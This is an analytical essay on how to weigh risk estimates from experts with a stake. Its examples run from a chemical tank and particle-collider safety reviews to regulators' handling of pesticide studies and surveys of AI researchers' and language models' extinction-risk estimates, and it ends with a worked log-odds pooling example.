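This argument seems right about belief. Suppose the resident gives the engineer's word less weight because of her stake, also hears from an independent inspector, and ends up 90% confident that the tank is safe. He has already accounted for the engineer's stake in reaching that figure. If he then requires 95% confidence to believe a company but only 90% to believe anyone else, he counts the stake twice.

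Dare and Kingsbury do support putting the burden of proof on the case for acting when safety is at stake. Suppose a handyman clearing the gutters of a two-storey house finds his ladder too short and asks the owner whether the one in the garage is safe. The owner should have to show that it is, because leaving the gutters full of leaves is a much smaller mistake than letting the handyman fall. The burden depends on who could get hurt and has little to do with who gains. If a charity owned the ammonia tank and made nothing from it, the children at the school would be in as much danger and the charity would have as much to prove. Profit matters later, when the tank's owner tries to meet the burden with only its own assurance.

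They also find two exceptions where an unequal burden helps people find the truth. A used-car buyer generally has to find the car's faults himself because the seller, who knows the car far better, has a motive to hide them. With income tax, the burden falls on the taxpayer because she has the records. If she can't prove what she earned, the tax collector's assessment stands.

The two rules conflict for the tank, because the company has a motive to hide bad news and holds the only copy of the logs. The town can combine them by making the company produce the logs and the scans and having someone else interpret them. It can also borrow the default from tax law, so that if the company won't produce its records, the town uses the academic's estimate of 1 in 50.

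### A threshold for action

In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik also objects to putting the burden of proof on action, at least in the popular form where we assume the worst until someone proves otherwise. Suppose two new pesticides have each had a single preliminary study, and one looks very likely to cause cancer while the other shows no sign of it. Since neither study is conclusive, regulators following this rule would treat both as serious carcinogens and spend as much effort restricting the second as the first. Tomasik would rather assign them probabilities, say 0.9 and 0.4, and compare expected harms.

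The rule can also prolong an existing danger. Paper mills that bleach with chlorine produce dioxins, which are extremely toxic. If someone invented an equally cheap bleach with unfamiliar by-products, the by-products would probably be less harmful than dioxins, but a mill that had to prove them safe first would keep using chlorine for years.

These objections work against a burden that tells people what to assume. A burden can instead tell them what to do and leave their credences alone. Suppose that keeping the tank gains the town 1 unit if the tank is safe and loses 99 if it isn't. If p is the probability of disaster, the town should keep the tank only if

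1 × (1 − p) > 99 × p

and so only if p is below 1%. More generally, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. A resident with a credence of 3% in disaster expects 0.97 − 2.97, or a loss of 2 units, and should vote to remove the tank. He doesn't have to pretend that the risk is higher than 3%. He can even say that the tank is very probably safe.

This is Tomasik's own method, and it gives supporters of the burden most of what they want. Where a mistake would be terrible and the benefit modest, the company has to bring the risk below a demanding limit, and an open question counts against it. The limit moves with the benefit, though, so a new bleach that replaces a known poison faces an easier test. Tomasik himself wants great caution with new and transformative technologies such as molecular nanotechnology. If one works, people can enjoy it for billions of years,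 so a delay costs little, while a failure might be permanent. (He adds that excessive caution could let less scrupulous developers get there first.)

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the company makes the 1 unit of gain but would bear only 9 of the 99 units of loss, and the town would bear the rest. The company's own threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. At a risk of 3%, the company will want to keep the tank and the town should want it gone, even though they agree about the danger. Clifford's shipowner was insured, so he might have found a very high risk acceptable. An expert's stake can therefore bias her recommendation without biasing her estimate, so the town should ask the engineer for a probability and judge for itself whether the tank should stay.

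Uncertainty about the experts' biases can push a risk over the threshold even if the biases are as likely to raise the estimates as to lower them. The resident who averaged 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 in log-odds got about 0.45%, which is under the 1% limit. But 0.45% is the middle of a range, and the decision should depend on the average probability across that range. The average is higher because the risk could be several percentage points above 0.45% but can't be more than 0.45 points below it. If the two experts make only ordinary errors of one unit of log-odds, and the errors follow a bell curve, the average is about 0.6%. If each expert also has a stake whose effect is uncertain by two units, the average is about 1.4% and the tank should go. The company therefore has a reason to publish whatever would show how far its engineer's estimate is biased, since that could bring the figure down.

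### What is at stake for the person who believes

Unlike the engineer, the resident may gain nothing from having one answer believed. He can still have a great deal at stake, because his children go to the school and a mistake could kill them. Arguments about the burden of proof often confuse these two kinds of stake. The expert's stake in being believed affects how good her estimate is as evidence, while the harm a mistake could do affects how much evidence is enough.

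Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the harm that follows from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid judging this harm. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

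Richard Jeffrey replied a few years later that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, much as the engineer can say "1 in 1,000" and leave the vote to the town. Rudner had anticipated this and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is right. Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's argument in 2000 by looking at choices that scientists make before they have a number to report. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a dioxin study disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone who is most afraid of missing a carcinogen may count a borderline slide that someone more afraid of needless regulation would leave out, so these fears can affect the data before anyone calculates a risk.

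Statistical conventions also contain a judgement of this kind. Van Zwanenberg, Millstone and Livingston Ortolani (2025), in *Asymmetric evaluations of scientific evidence indicating harm*, point out that researchers usually allow at most a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there, but often a 20% chance of missing one that is. This may suit a journal trying to keep false discoveries out of the literature, but a regulator who applies the same limits when deciding whether a pesticide causes cancer accepts a much higher chance of the more dangerous mistake.

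The engineer faces the same kind of choice, and fear for her job may lead her to demand stronger evidence than the town would before she calls a weld defective. She can address this by reporting the risk twice, first counting the borderline welds as sound and then counting them as defective. If the first figure is 1 in 1,000 and the second is 1 in 80, the town can see how much the lower figure depends on her choice of standard.

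Some philosophers go further and hold that the higher the stakes, the more evidence a person needs to know something or be justified in believing it. This view is called pragmatic encroachment. Jason Stanley defended it in 2005 with a much-discussed example. A woman remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on it, she seems to know that the bank will be open this Saturday. But if she will miss a vital payment unless it is open, Stanley thinks she doesn't know, even though her memory is just as good. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath had argued in 2002 that a person is justified in believing something only if it would be rational to act as though it were true. On their view, a resident who is 97% sure that the tank is safe isn't justified in believing so when the threshold is 1%, but he could be justified in believing that a concert is on a certain date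 if that were equally probable.

The main objection to pragmatic encroachment is that knowledge should depend only on evidence and other matters connected with truth. Suppose two neighbours have read the same reports on the tank, and only one has a child at the school. According to pragmatic encroachment, the other neighbour might know that the tank is safe while the parent doesn't. The parent could then come to know it by moving the child to another school, without learning anything about the tank. Opponents say that both neighbours know the same amount and that the parent needs to be surer before acting.

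The town doesn't have to settle this, because the credence is 3% and the threshold 1% on either view. Pragmatic encroachment also doesn't support a special burden on those who profit, because it raises the standard for the claim that the tank is safe no matter who makes it. It may even help those who profit. For the engineer, the worse mistake is to believe wrongly that the tank is dangerous, so by the same reasoning she would need unusually good evidence to know that it was.

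### Physicists who assessed their own machines

Particle physicists have twice had to judge whether a machine that their own field wanted to run could destroy the Earth. The first was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In one speculative scenario, its collisions would create a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same until it had consumed the planet. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger around 1999. Both had theoretical reasons for thinking it impossible, but they also looked for evidence that didn't depend on theory alone. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The groups used facts like this to calculate upper limits on the risk.

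The limits were less comforting than the reviewers made them sound. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) converts them into expected deaths by multiplying them by the roughly 6 billion people then alive. One group's main limit, 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life, allows up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit from the other group, led by Wit Busza, was 1 in 100,000, which allows up to 60,000. In an earlier draft, Busza and colleagues had described a limit ten times weaker than that as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent criticised such remarks, and the group withdrew them, saying that it wasn't trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knows, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised paper, and its website still directed readers to the original in 2003.

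Kent in effect uses an action threshold. He guesses that most people would have refused to allow the experiment if it were certain to kill more than about ten members of the public. In expected deaths, ten people is equivalent to a 1 in 600 million risk of killing all 6 billion, so a limit of 1 in 50 million is twelve times too weak to guarantee that the risk is acceptable. The aim of British policy on nuclear waste is to keep the yearly chance of an accident that kills a handful of people below 1 in a million. Applying that policy here would require a risk of extinction far below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. The head of the review panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

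He was partly right. As Kent himself stresses, an upper limit isn't an estimate, and the real risk is zero if current theory is correct. The threshold should be compared with a credence that also takes account of the theory. Suppose a reader gives the theoretical arguments a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and thinks the limit of 2 in 100 million would hold even then. The overall risk is at most 2 in 100 billion, or 0.12 expected deaths. But Kent warns that the two safeguards aren't independent, because calculating the limits also takes some theory, and whatever undermined one might undermine the other. The mistake in the original reassurances was the claim that the limits were enough by themselves.

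The second machine was CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and the fear was that it might produce a black hole. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the case for its safety changed:

- In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001, two teams showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could.
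- In 2003, a CERN group said that any such black holes would evaporate at once.
- In 2004, a respected physicist questioned the theory of evaporation.
- In 2008, a new paper argued from the survival of certain stars, and from how slowly some black holes would grow, that there was no significant risk.

All five members of the group CERN set up to assess safety came from its own theory division. One of them had co-written the 2008 paper, whose other author was expecting a visiting position at CERN. John Ellis, one of the five, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion".

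Ellis seems to have meant that the cosmic-ray argument had already settled the question. In the same interview, he said that this argument always answered new speculations, and that the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate it. An astronomer who agreed to review whether the Earth is flat might also call the outcome a foregone conclusion. If Ellis instead meant that the group would have declared the collider safe whatever it found, then b, the chance that a stake fixes the report, was 1 and the declaration was worthless as evidence. The changing arguments are more troubling. When a conclusion survives the loss of one justification after another, we have some reason to think it never depended on them, though physicists who had relied on cosmic rays all along would have behaved in much the same way.

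Johnson also objects to how CERN talked about the risk. One of its senior scientists told a reporter that officials had instructions to call the probability zero instead of very small. The co-author of the 2008 paper once mentioned a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but that figure leaves out the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken. Johnson cites research suggesting that as many as 1 in 100 life-science papers may contain errors serious enough to justify retraction. Suppose the safety paper had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk given such a flaw was 1 in a million. The total risk would be 1 in 100 million, or 60 expected deaths, and the 10⁻⁴⁰ would have no meaningful effect on it. The 1 in a million is invented, and a flawed argument for safety doesn't make a machine dangerous, but the example shows why a reader should focus on the chance of error.

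Of these authors, Johnson comes closest to defending a burden on belief. He wants courts to be more sceptical of a safety assessment when the assessors' careers depend on it, and when the argument is long and full of discretionary choices, because bias can influence those choices but couldn't make anyone think that 2 + 2 = 5. These are good reasons for a large discount, but they don't require a separate rule about proof, because a court that has set b correctly has already taken them into account.

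He also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiments with what they say about risks in which they have no stake. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from the LHC "essentially nonexistent". Yet she argued for tighter regulation of banks because unlikely disasters deserve attention and experts can be short-sighted and have conflicts of interest. She could reasonably trust physicists more than financial experts, though, since financial crises happen every few decades and no collider is known to have caused a disaster. Randall noticed the tension herself and wrote that she didn't quite know how to resolve it.

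Kent wants experts with no stake to take part in such debates, but Johnson doubts that any exist, because by CERN's count half of the world's particle physicists use its machines. Dividing the work would partly solve this problem. Only physicists can estimate the chance of making a strangelet, but deciding how much risk is acceptable takes no physics, and Kent complains that physicists and laboratory administrators made that decision too. He wants society to agree on a limit well before anyone proposes the experiment. Some physicists can also take on the job of attacking the safety case. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* argues that someone has to play devil's advocate, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of error is excellent by ordinary scientific standards but alarming when the risk is the end of the world.

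Both colliders ran for years without disaster, but that is almost no evidence about the quality of the reviews. Even if the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the Earth would still have had a 99.999% chance of surviving. Clifford's shipowner could likewise have had a safe voyage by luck.

### Regulators who check bad news harder

Government regulators are supposed to do the inspection that Clifford's shipowner skipped. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues studied four cases and conclude that regulators scrutinized evidence of harm much more severely than evidence of safety. The table gives their counts for two of the cases, both reviews from 2013. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed the sweetener aspartame, and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reviewed whether the weedkiller glyphosate damages DNA.

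| Review | Studies finding no harm | Of these, discounted | Studies finding harm | Of these, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspartame | 81 | 19 (23%) | 73 | 73 (100%) |
| Glyphosate and DNA | 60 | 3 (5%) | 49 | 48 (98%) |

Selecting studies this way can make divided evidence look almost unanimous. If 50 studies found that a chemical was harmful and 50 of the same quality found no harm, a regulator who applied the glyphosate percentages would keep about 48 that found no harm and one that found harm.

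The counts alone don't prove a double standard. If aspartame is harmless, most of the studies that found harm must have gone wrong somewhere, and a fair reviewer would find more faults in them. But a regulator can't assume that aspartame is harmless while deciding which studies to believe, because that is the question the studies are meant to answer. EFSA's representatives also dispute the figures, saying that its panel discounted 35% of the studies that found no harm and only 43% of those that found some. According to van Zwanenberg and colleagues, EFSA hasn't published the list of studies behind those percentages, while the critics' count comes with a reason for every classification. The critics have a stake as well, because one of them, Erik Millstone, co-wrote the original count for aspartame, and the team chose the four cases partly because it already knew them.

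Individual studies give better evidence, because readers can compare their flaws directly. In the glyphosate review, the institute accepted 15 of the 18 studies that found no harm and had acknowledged limitations, but none of the 48 that found harm and had limitations. In the 1980s, a British committee reviewed a group of fungicides and dismissed liver tumours in mice as probably due to chance. In one strain, 100% of the exposed females had developed tumours, compared with at most 8% of unexposed females in nearly 200 other studies. The committee also accepted without comment a study that tested one of the fungicides on only ten rats per group. Even if the fungicide had raised the tumour rate from 10% to 60%, a study that small would have missed the effect about a third of the time. Its reassuring result was therefore less than three times as likely if the fungicide was harmless as if it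 was a powerful carcinogen.

Van Zwanenberg and colleagues admit that they have little direct evidence of why this happens. Overworked officials may rely on the manufacturers' own assessments, and part of the German review was copied word for word from text by Monsanto, which made glyphosate. Some advisers may think it is their job to protect new products from false alarms. In 2006, a member of another British committee said that the committee had a particular responsibility to avoid false positives, and no other member objected. A regulator that has already approved a product also has its reputation to protect, so an official can have a stake in calling a product safe without having money in the company that makes it.

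They don't object to every asymmetry. Regulators may restrict a drug because of one good study showing serious side effects, but ask for several large trials before approving it. That is legitimate if the regulators say openly that they are doing it and why. But they must not treat the same flaw as fatal in one study and trivial in another. This matches the distinction between a burden on action and a burden on belief. A regulator can demand more evidence to allow a product than to restrict it, but it should first judge all the studies by the same standard.

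That leaves the burden on inquiry, and with it the question of whether the company should examine good news harder or only as hard as bad news. Suppose the engineer has a test that is right 80% of the time, and that a second test would make its errors independently of the first. She could follow any of three policies:

| Policy | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Credence in danger after "safe", starting from 10% |
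|---|---|---|
| Test once | 4 | 2.7% |
| Repeat only alarming tests, and warn only if both are alarming | 2.7 | 4.0% |
| Repeat only reassuring tests, and reassure only if both are reassuring | 16 | 0.7% |

Only the last policy brings the resident below the 1% threshold. If the engineer double-checks only bad news, her reassurance is weaker evidence than if she had tested once. If she double-checks only good news, as Clifford would presumably have wanted the shipowner to, her reassurance becomes four times as strong. She will also raise more false alarms, calling 36% of safe tanks dangerous instead of 20%. That is justified when missing a dangerous tank could mean a leak next to a school, but might not be when only a batch of belt buckles is at stake. The resident also has to know which policy the engineer followed, because she could report "safe" under any of the three.

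Regulators reviewing the tests could judge whether a study's methods are sound before they learn whether it found any harm. Orchestras take a similar precaution when they hold auditions behind a screen. Dare and Kingsbury mention that in 1970, before they began doing this, only 5% of the musicians in the top five American orchestras were women. By 1990 the share had reached 25%, and the screens accounted for a good part of the rise.

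## Applying the steps to estimates of AI risk

Anyone who discounts AI companies' risk estimates because of who pays the estimators is assuming that pay affects the estimates. A few surveys of AI researchers have sorted the answers by employer. Company researchers and academics gave similar answers to most questions about danger. Safety researchers differed much more from both groups, though their stakes may explain only a small part of the gap.

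### Estimates sorted by employer

The most widely quoted figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. They asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

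The median estimate was 5% in both industry and academia. If a company job lowered estimates by 0.64 units of log-odds, the starting guess from the forensic experiment, and the two groups were otherwise alike, the industry median would have been about 2.7%. The equal medians are therefore some evidence against a large downward bias, but not strong evidence, because people like round numbers such as 5%, and two groups can share a median even if one leans higher. "Industry" also includes many more companies than the few that build the most powerful models.

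In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and compared three professional groups. He asked them to rate their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), not to estimate a probability. Some statements were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The table gives average ratings.

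| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

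If company jobs made people play down danger, industry researchers should be the most dismissive on every statement. They are slightly more dismissive than academics on the first and last statements and slightly less so on the other three. These differences mean little, because the groups are so small that chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.3 between academics and industry researchers. The percentages Field gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people, including 57 in academia, 14 in industry and 8 in safety.

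The gap of 1.7 between academics and safety researchers on the first statement is too large to attribute to chance. But most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also based, so their answers may represent that fellowship better than the profession.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a clearer difference between researchers at companies and universities, though on another question. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. These included seven employees of frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), four former employees and nine academics. The academics were more sceptical that AI would start improving itself at an explosive rate. Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the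 most severe and urgent risks.

A stake in an AI company could push estimates of AI risk upwards. Someone who expects explosive progress has reason to think both that her shares will be worth a lot and that AI could get out of control. If the shares make her too confident about progress, they may also make her too worried about risk. But company researchers can see unreleased models, so their expectation of faster progress may come from knowing more.

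The four former employees could in principle help separate these explanations, because they once had the access and no longer draw the salary. But four is too few, and some may have kept their shares. Field and colleagues also found ten of their participants through recommendations and professional contacts, and 157 of the 182 people they invited didn't take part.

A much larger study has the opposite problem, because hardly any of its experts came from the companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest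 figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these figures aren't comparable with a 5% chance of extinction.

Only nine of the 272 experts worked for frontier companies. If all nine gave answers 30 percentage points too low, the panel's average would fall by about one point. Company stakes could therefore hardly have distorted the average, but nine people are also too few to tell whether such stakes distort experts' answers.

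Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of those interests. Anonymity removes the reward for publicly giving a convenient answer, but it doesn't reduce motivated reasoning. It also prevents readers from comparing the answers of people with different stakes.

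### Why a greatest worry is not a probability

Some people cite a University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), as evidence that AI researchers don't take extinction seriously. The team invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. Only 3.4% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation.

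In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam adds that the share was about the same in academia and industry. She was the team's main coder, reading the answers and sorting them into categories.

The 3.4% is a share of people, and we can't infer from it how likely any of them thought extinction was. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, most might still name misinformation as their greatest worry, because they think it is certain to do harm and is already doing so. Perhaps three would name extinction because it would be the worst outcome. The survey would then report 3%, although all 100 put the chance at 5%. The share can also be higher than the estimated chance, since someone who puts extinction at 1 in 1,000 may still worry about it most.

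The earlier survey shows that researchers combine these views. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, and 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The median estimate of the chance of extinction in the same population was 5%. So the two surveys hardly conflict, though people often present them as opposed.

The 3.4% also depends on how the London team drew its categories. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to the 3.4% for existential risk gives 12%, an upper limit because the team could put one answer into up to three categories. Some of the added answers probably had nothing to do with extinction.

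Employers do seem to matter for other worries. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI. None of them named environmental damage as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations. We would expect both results if a company stake made people play down harm. But 7% of the researchers in firms named hype, compared with 4% of the others, although we might have expected people whose employers profit from hype to mention it less.

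Respondents' answers about existential risk varied more with their beliefs about the technology than with where they worked. About 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

### The stake of the people who run the survey

AI Impacts, which ran the survey behind the 5% figure, may also have a stake. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the organisation has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. If a survey found no concern among researchers, such funders might be less interested in paying for another.

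This stake pushes towards a high figure, but it can't have directly changed the answers 1,321 researchers gave. It could have affected the choice of questions, their wording, who agreed to take part and which result went into the abstract, so those are the places to look for bias.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined an invitation to the survey after reading the questions, because he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom. If other sceptics did the same, the survey's risk estimates were too high. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in their invitations and offering $50 for taking part. They looked for signs that people with particular views had dropped out and found none that would change the results much. However, only 15% of the people they reached responded, and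 the views of the other 85% are unknown.

The wording does seem to matter. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by pointing out that respondents got one of three extinction questions at random, and that the medians were all 5% or 10%. The median was 10% for a question about extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI, but 5% for the broader question about extinction caused by AI advances of any kind. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so at least one of these medians must be wrong. Going from 5% to 10% adds 0.75 to the log-odds, more than the 0.64 we took as a first guess at the effect of a stake.

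Wording can have far larger effects on people with less expertise. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower answers after seeing examples of low-probability events. AI researchers might be less easily swayed, but a reader who examines a survey's funders but not its questions is probably ignoring the larger source of error.

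Katja Grace, who led the survey, told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction. That is a reason to think she is fair-minded, though she is judging her own work. A stronger defence is that the survey answers are public, so critics can recalculate the figures without trusting her.

### Separating the stake from everything else

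Safety researchers worry more about AI risk than other AI researchers do, and their jobs depend on the risk being serious. But their jobs may not explain the whole difference. They may have been worried before they applied, and they may have read more of the arguments or seen evidence that others haven't.

Prior belief alone could produce a large gap between the estimates of safety researchers and those of AI researchers as a whole. Suppose AI researchers' honest estimates centre on 5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 units of log-odds, and the most worried quarter go into safety work. If nobody changes their estimate after taking the job, the safety researchers will still average about 26%, and an outsider who attributed the gap to their salaries would be wrong.

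A survey at Harvard shows how much selection can affect risk estimates even when no salaries are involved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an audience's answers to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% for AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference. The organisers had also changed the question slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years since the researchers answered.

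Familiarity is harder to interpret because it seems to raise or lower estimates depending on what people are familiar with. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 9% among respondents who had thought more about the question and 5% among those who had thought less. Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. About 63% of his respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

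The arguments may be good and persuade those who study them, or people who find them silly may stop reading. We can't tell which from either survey, because respondents to both had already decided how much to read.

People who are more familiar with AI tend to be less concerned about it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public on 71 short scenarios of what AI might do. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging each scenario overall. Company salaries are unlikely to explain this, since the experts were academics. They may understand the technology better, or they may have gone into AI because they liked it. They also have careers in the field, a stake that no disclosure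 form would list.

The largest gap between groups of experts is between superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) and specialists, not between employers. In a forecasting tournament on existential risks, their estimates for AI differed by roughly a factor of ten, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). For small probabilities, that is about 2.3 units of log-odds. A single figure for the whole tournament, such as the 3% that Saeri and colleagues quote, doesn't show this gap.

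Superforecasters give lower estimates of AI risk than specialists do, and most have little to gain from a particular answer, but the gap may not be due only to the specialists' bias. Specialists also know more about AI, and many chose the field because it worried them. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions whose answers could later be checked, and their skill at those may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

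Some experts appear to disagree because they answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median expert estimate of 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, if AI advances rapidly by 2030. An expert who agrees with that 10%, thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and puts the risk at 1% without it would estimate the overall risk at 3.7%. Someone who compared her 10% with another expert's overall estimate of 3.7% might look for a stake to explain a disagreement that doesn't exist.

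To isolate the effect of a stake, researchers could survey the same people before and after they change jobs. If 50 academics joined AI companies and their estimates fell, while those of 50 similar academics who stayed didn't, the new jobs would be the likely cause. But what the academics learned at the companies, rather than their stake, might have reassured them. Researchers could check this by also surveying people who later left and sold their shares, since they would no longer have the stake but would still know what they had learned. None of the surveys here followed people in this way, so the best available correction for a stake in AI is still a guess based on other fields.

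### Whether language models are a disinterested check

Language models have no salaries or shares, which makes them an appealing alternative to human experts. In November 2026, Kauk put the general extinction question from the AI Impacts survey to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers.

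Kauk thinks the models' similar answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. They probably reflect the training data, which may include the published results of the same survey, and the choices developers make when shaping the models' behaviour. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. A reader who averages the researchers' 5% with the models' 10% may therefore be counting the researchers' estimates twice.

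The number of models doesn't help much either, because models that learned from similar text probably make similar mistakes. All 241 may count as only one or two independent experts, like engineers under one management.

The companies' stakes could also affect the answers indirectly, since the companies decide how to train the models. Comparing developers whose interests differ is one way to check for this. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, with odds about 1.25 times as high (a shift of 0.22 in log-odds), which would raise an estimate of 10% to about 12%. Models that anyone can download gave much the same answers as those that companies keep private. This suggests that no developer's particular interests have a large effect, but these comparisons couldn't reveal a bias that the whole industry shares.

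More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, and this is harder to explain as repetition of what people have written. A typical model at the top of the price range gave 13.2%, compared with 7.0% at the bottom. A more capable model might assess the danger better, but it might also retain more of what worried people have written. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their best estimates, as we would expect if they were mostly repeating a figure from their training data.

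Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If models trained that way still produced 10%, the figure would be more informative, though the rest of their training data would still come from people. For now, the models' 10% is better treated as a summary of what people have written about AI risk than as an impartial judgment, and it should get little or no weight of its own in a pooled estimate.

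### Pooling one estimate

Suppose a reader has estimates from three groups. The figures below are invented but of the same order as those real experts give.

| Group | Estimate | Log-odds | Correction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 10% | −2.20 | None | 0.5 |
| Academics without company money | 5% | −2.94 | None | 1 |
| Safety-organisation staff | 30% | −0.85 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The reader gives both interested groups half weight because he is unsure how much their stakes have biased them. He doesn't correct the company staff's estimates, since he can't tell in which direction their stakes bias them. He thinks the safety staff's jobs bias their estimates upward, so he subtracts half a unit, which lowers their 30% to about 21%. The gap between safety staff and academics is 2.1 units, so he attributes roughly a quarter of it to the stake and the rest to honest disagreement.

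The weighted average is

(0.5 × −2.20 + 1 × −2.94 + 0.5 × −1.35) ÷ 2 = −2.36

which is a probability of 8.6%. The next table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| Company staff understate the risk by one unit | 10.8% |
| Company staff overstate it by one unit | 6.9% |
| Equal weights and no correction | 12.0% |
| Drop everyone with a stake | 5.0% |
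| Academics understate the risk by one unit | 13.5% |
| Academics overstate it by one unit | 5.4% |
| Average the probabilities instead of the log-odds | 10.2% |
| Add forecasters at 0.5%, with a weight of 1 | 3.4% |

Much of the argument about AI companies is over whether they exaggerate the danger or hide it. Here, the average ranges from 6.9% to 10.8% depending on which is assumed. The effect is modest because company staff have only a quarter of the total weight, so an error of one unit in their estimate moves the average by a quarter of a unit. When the direction of a group's bias is unclear, reducing its weight limits the error that the bias can cause.

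An equal error in the academics' estimate moves the answer twice as far, because their estimate has half the weight. The reader trusted them most and so didn't think to correct for their bias. Yet academics also have stakes in AI, as Kumar argues, and nobody has measured how much bias those stakes cause. If the reader drops every interested expert and relies only on the academics, an error of one unit in their estimate moves the answer by one unit.

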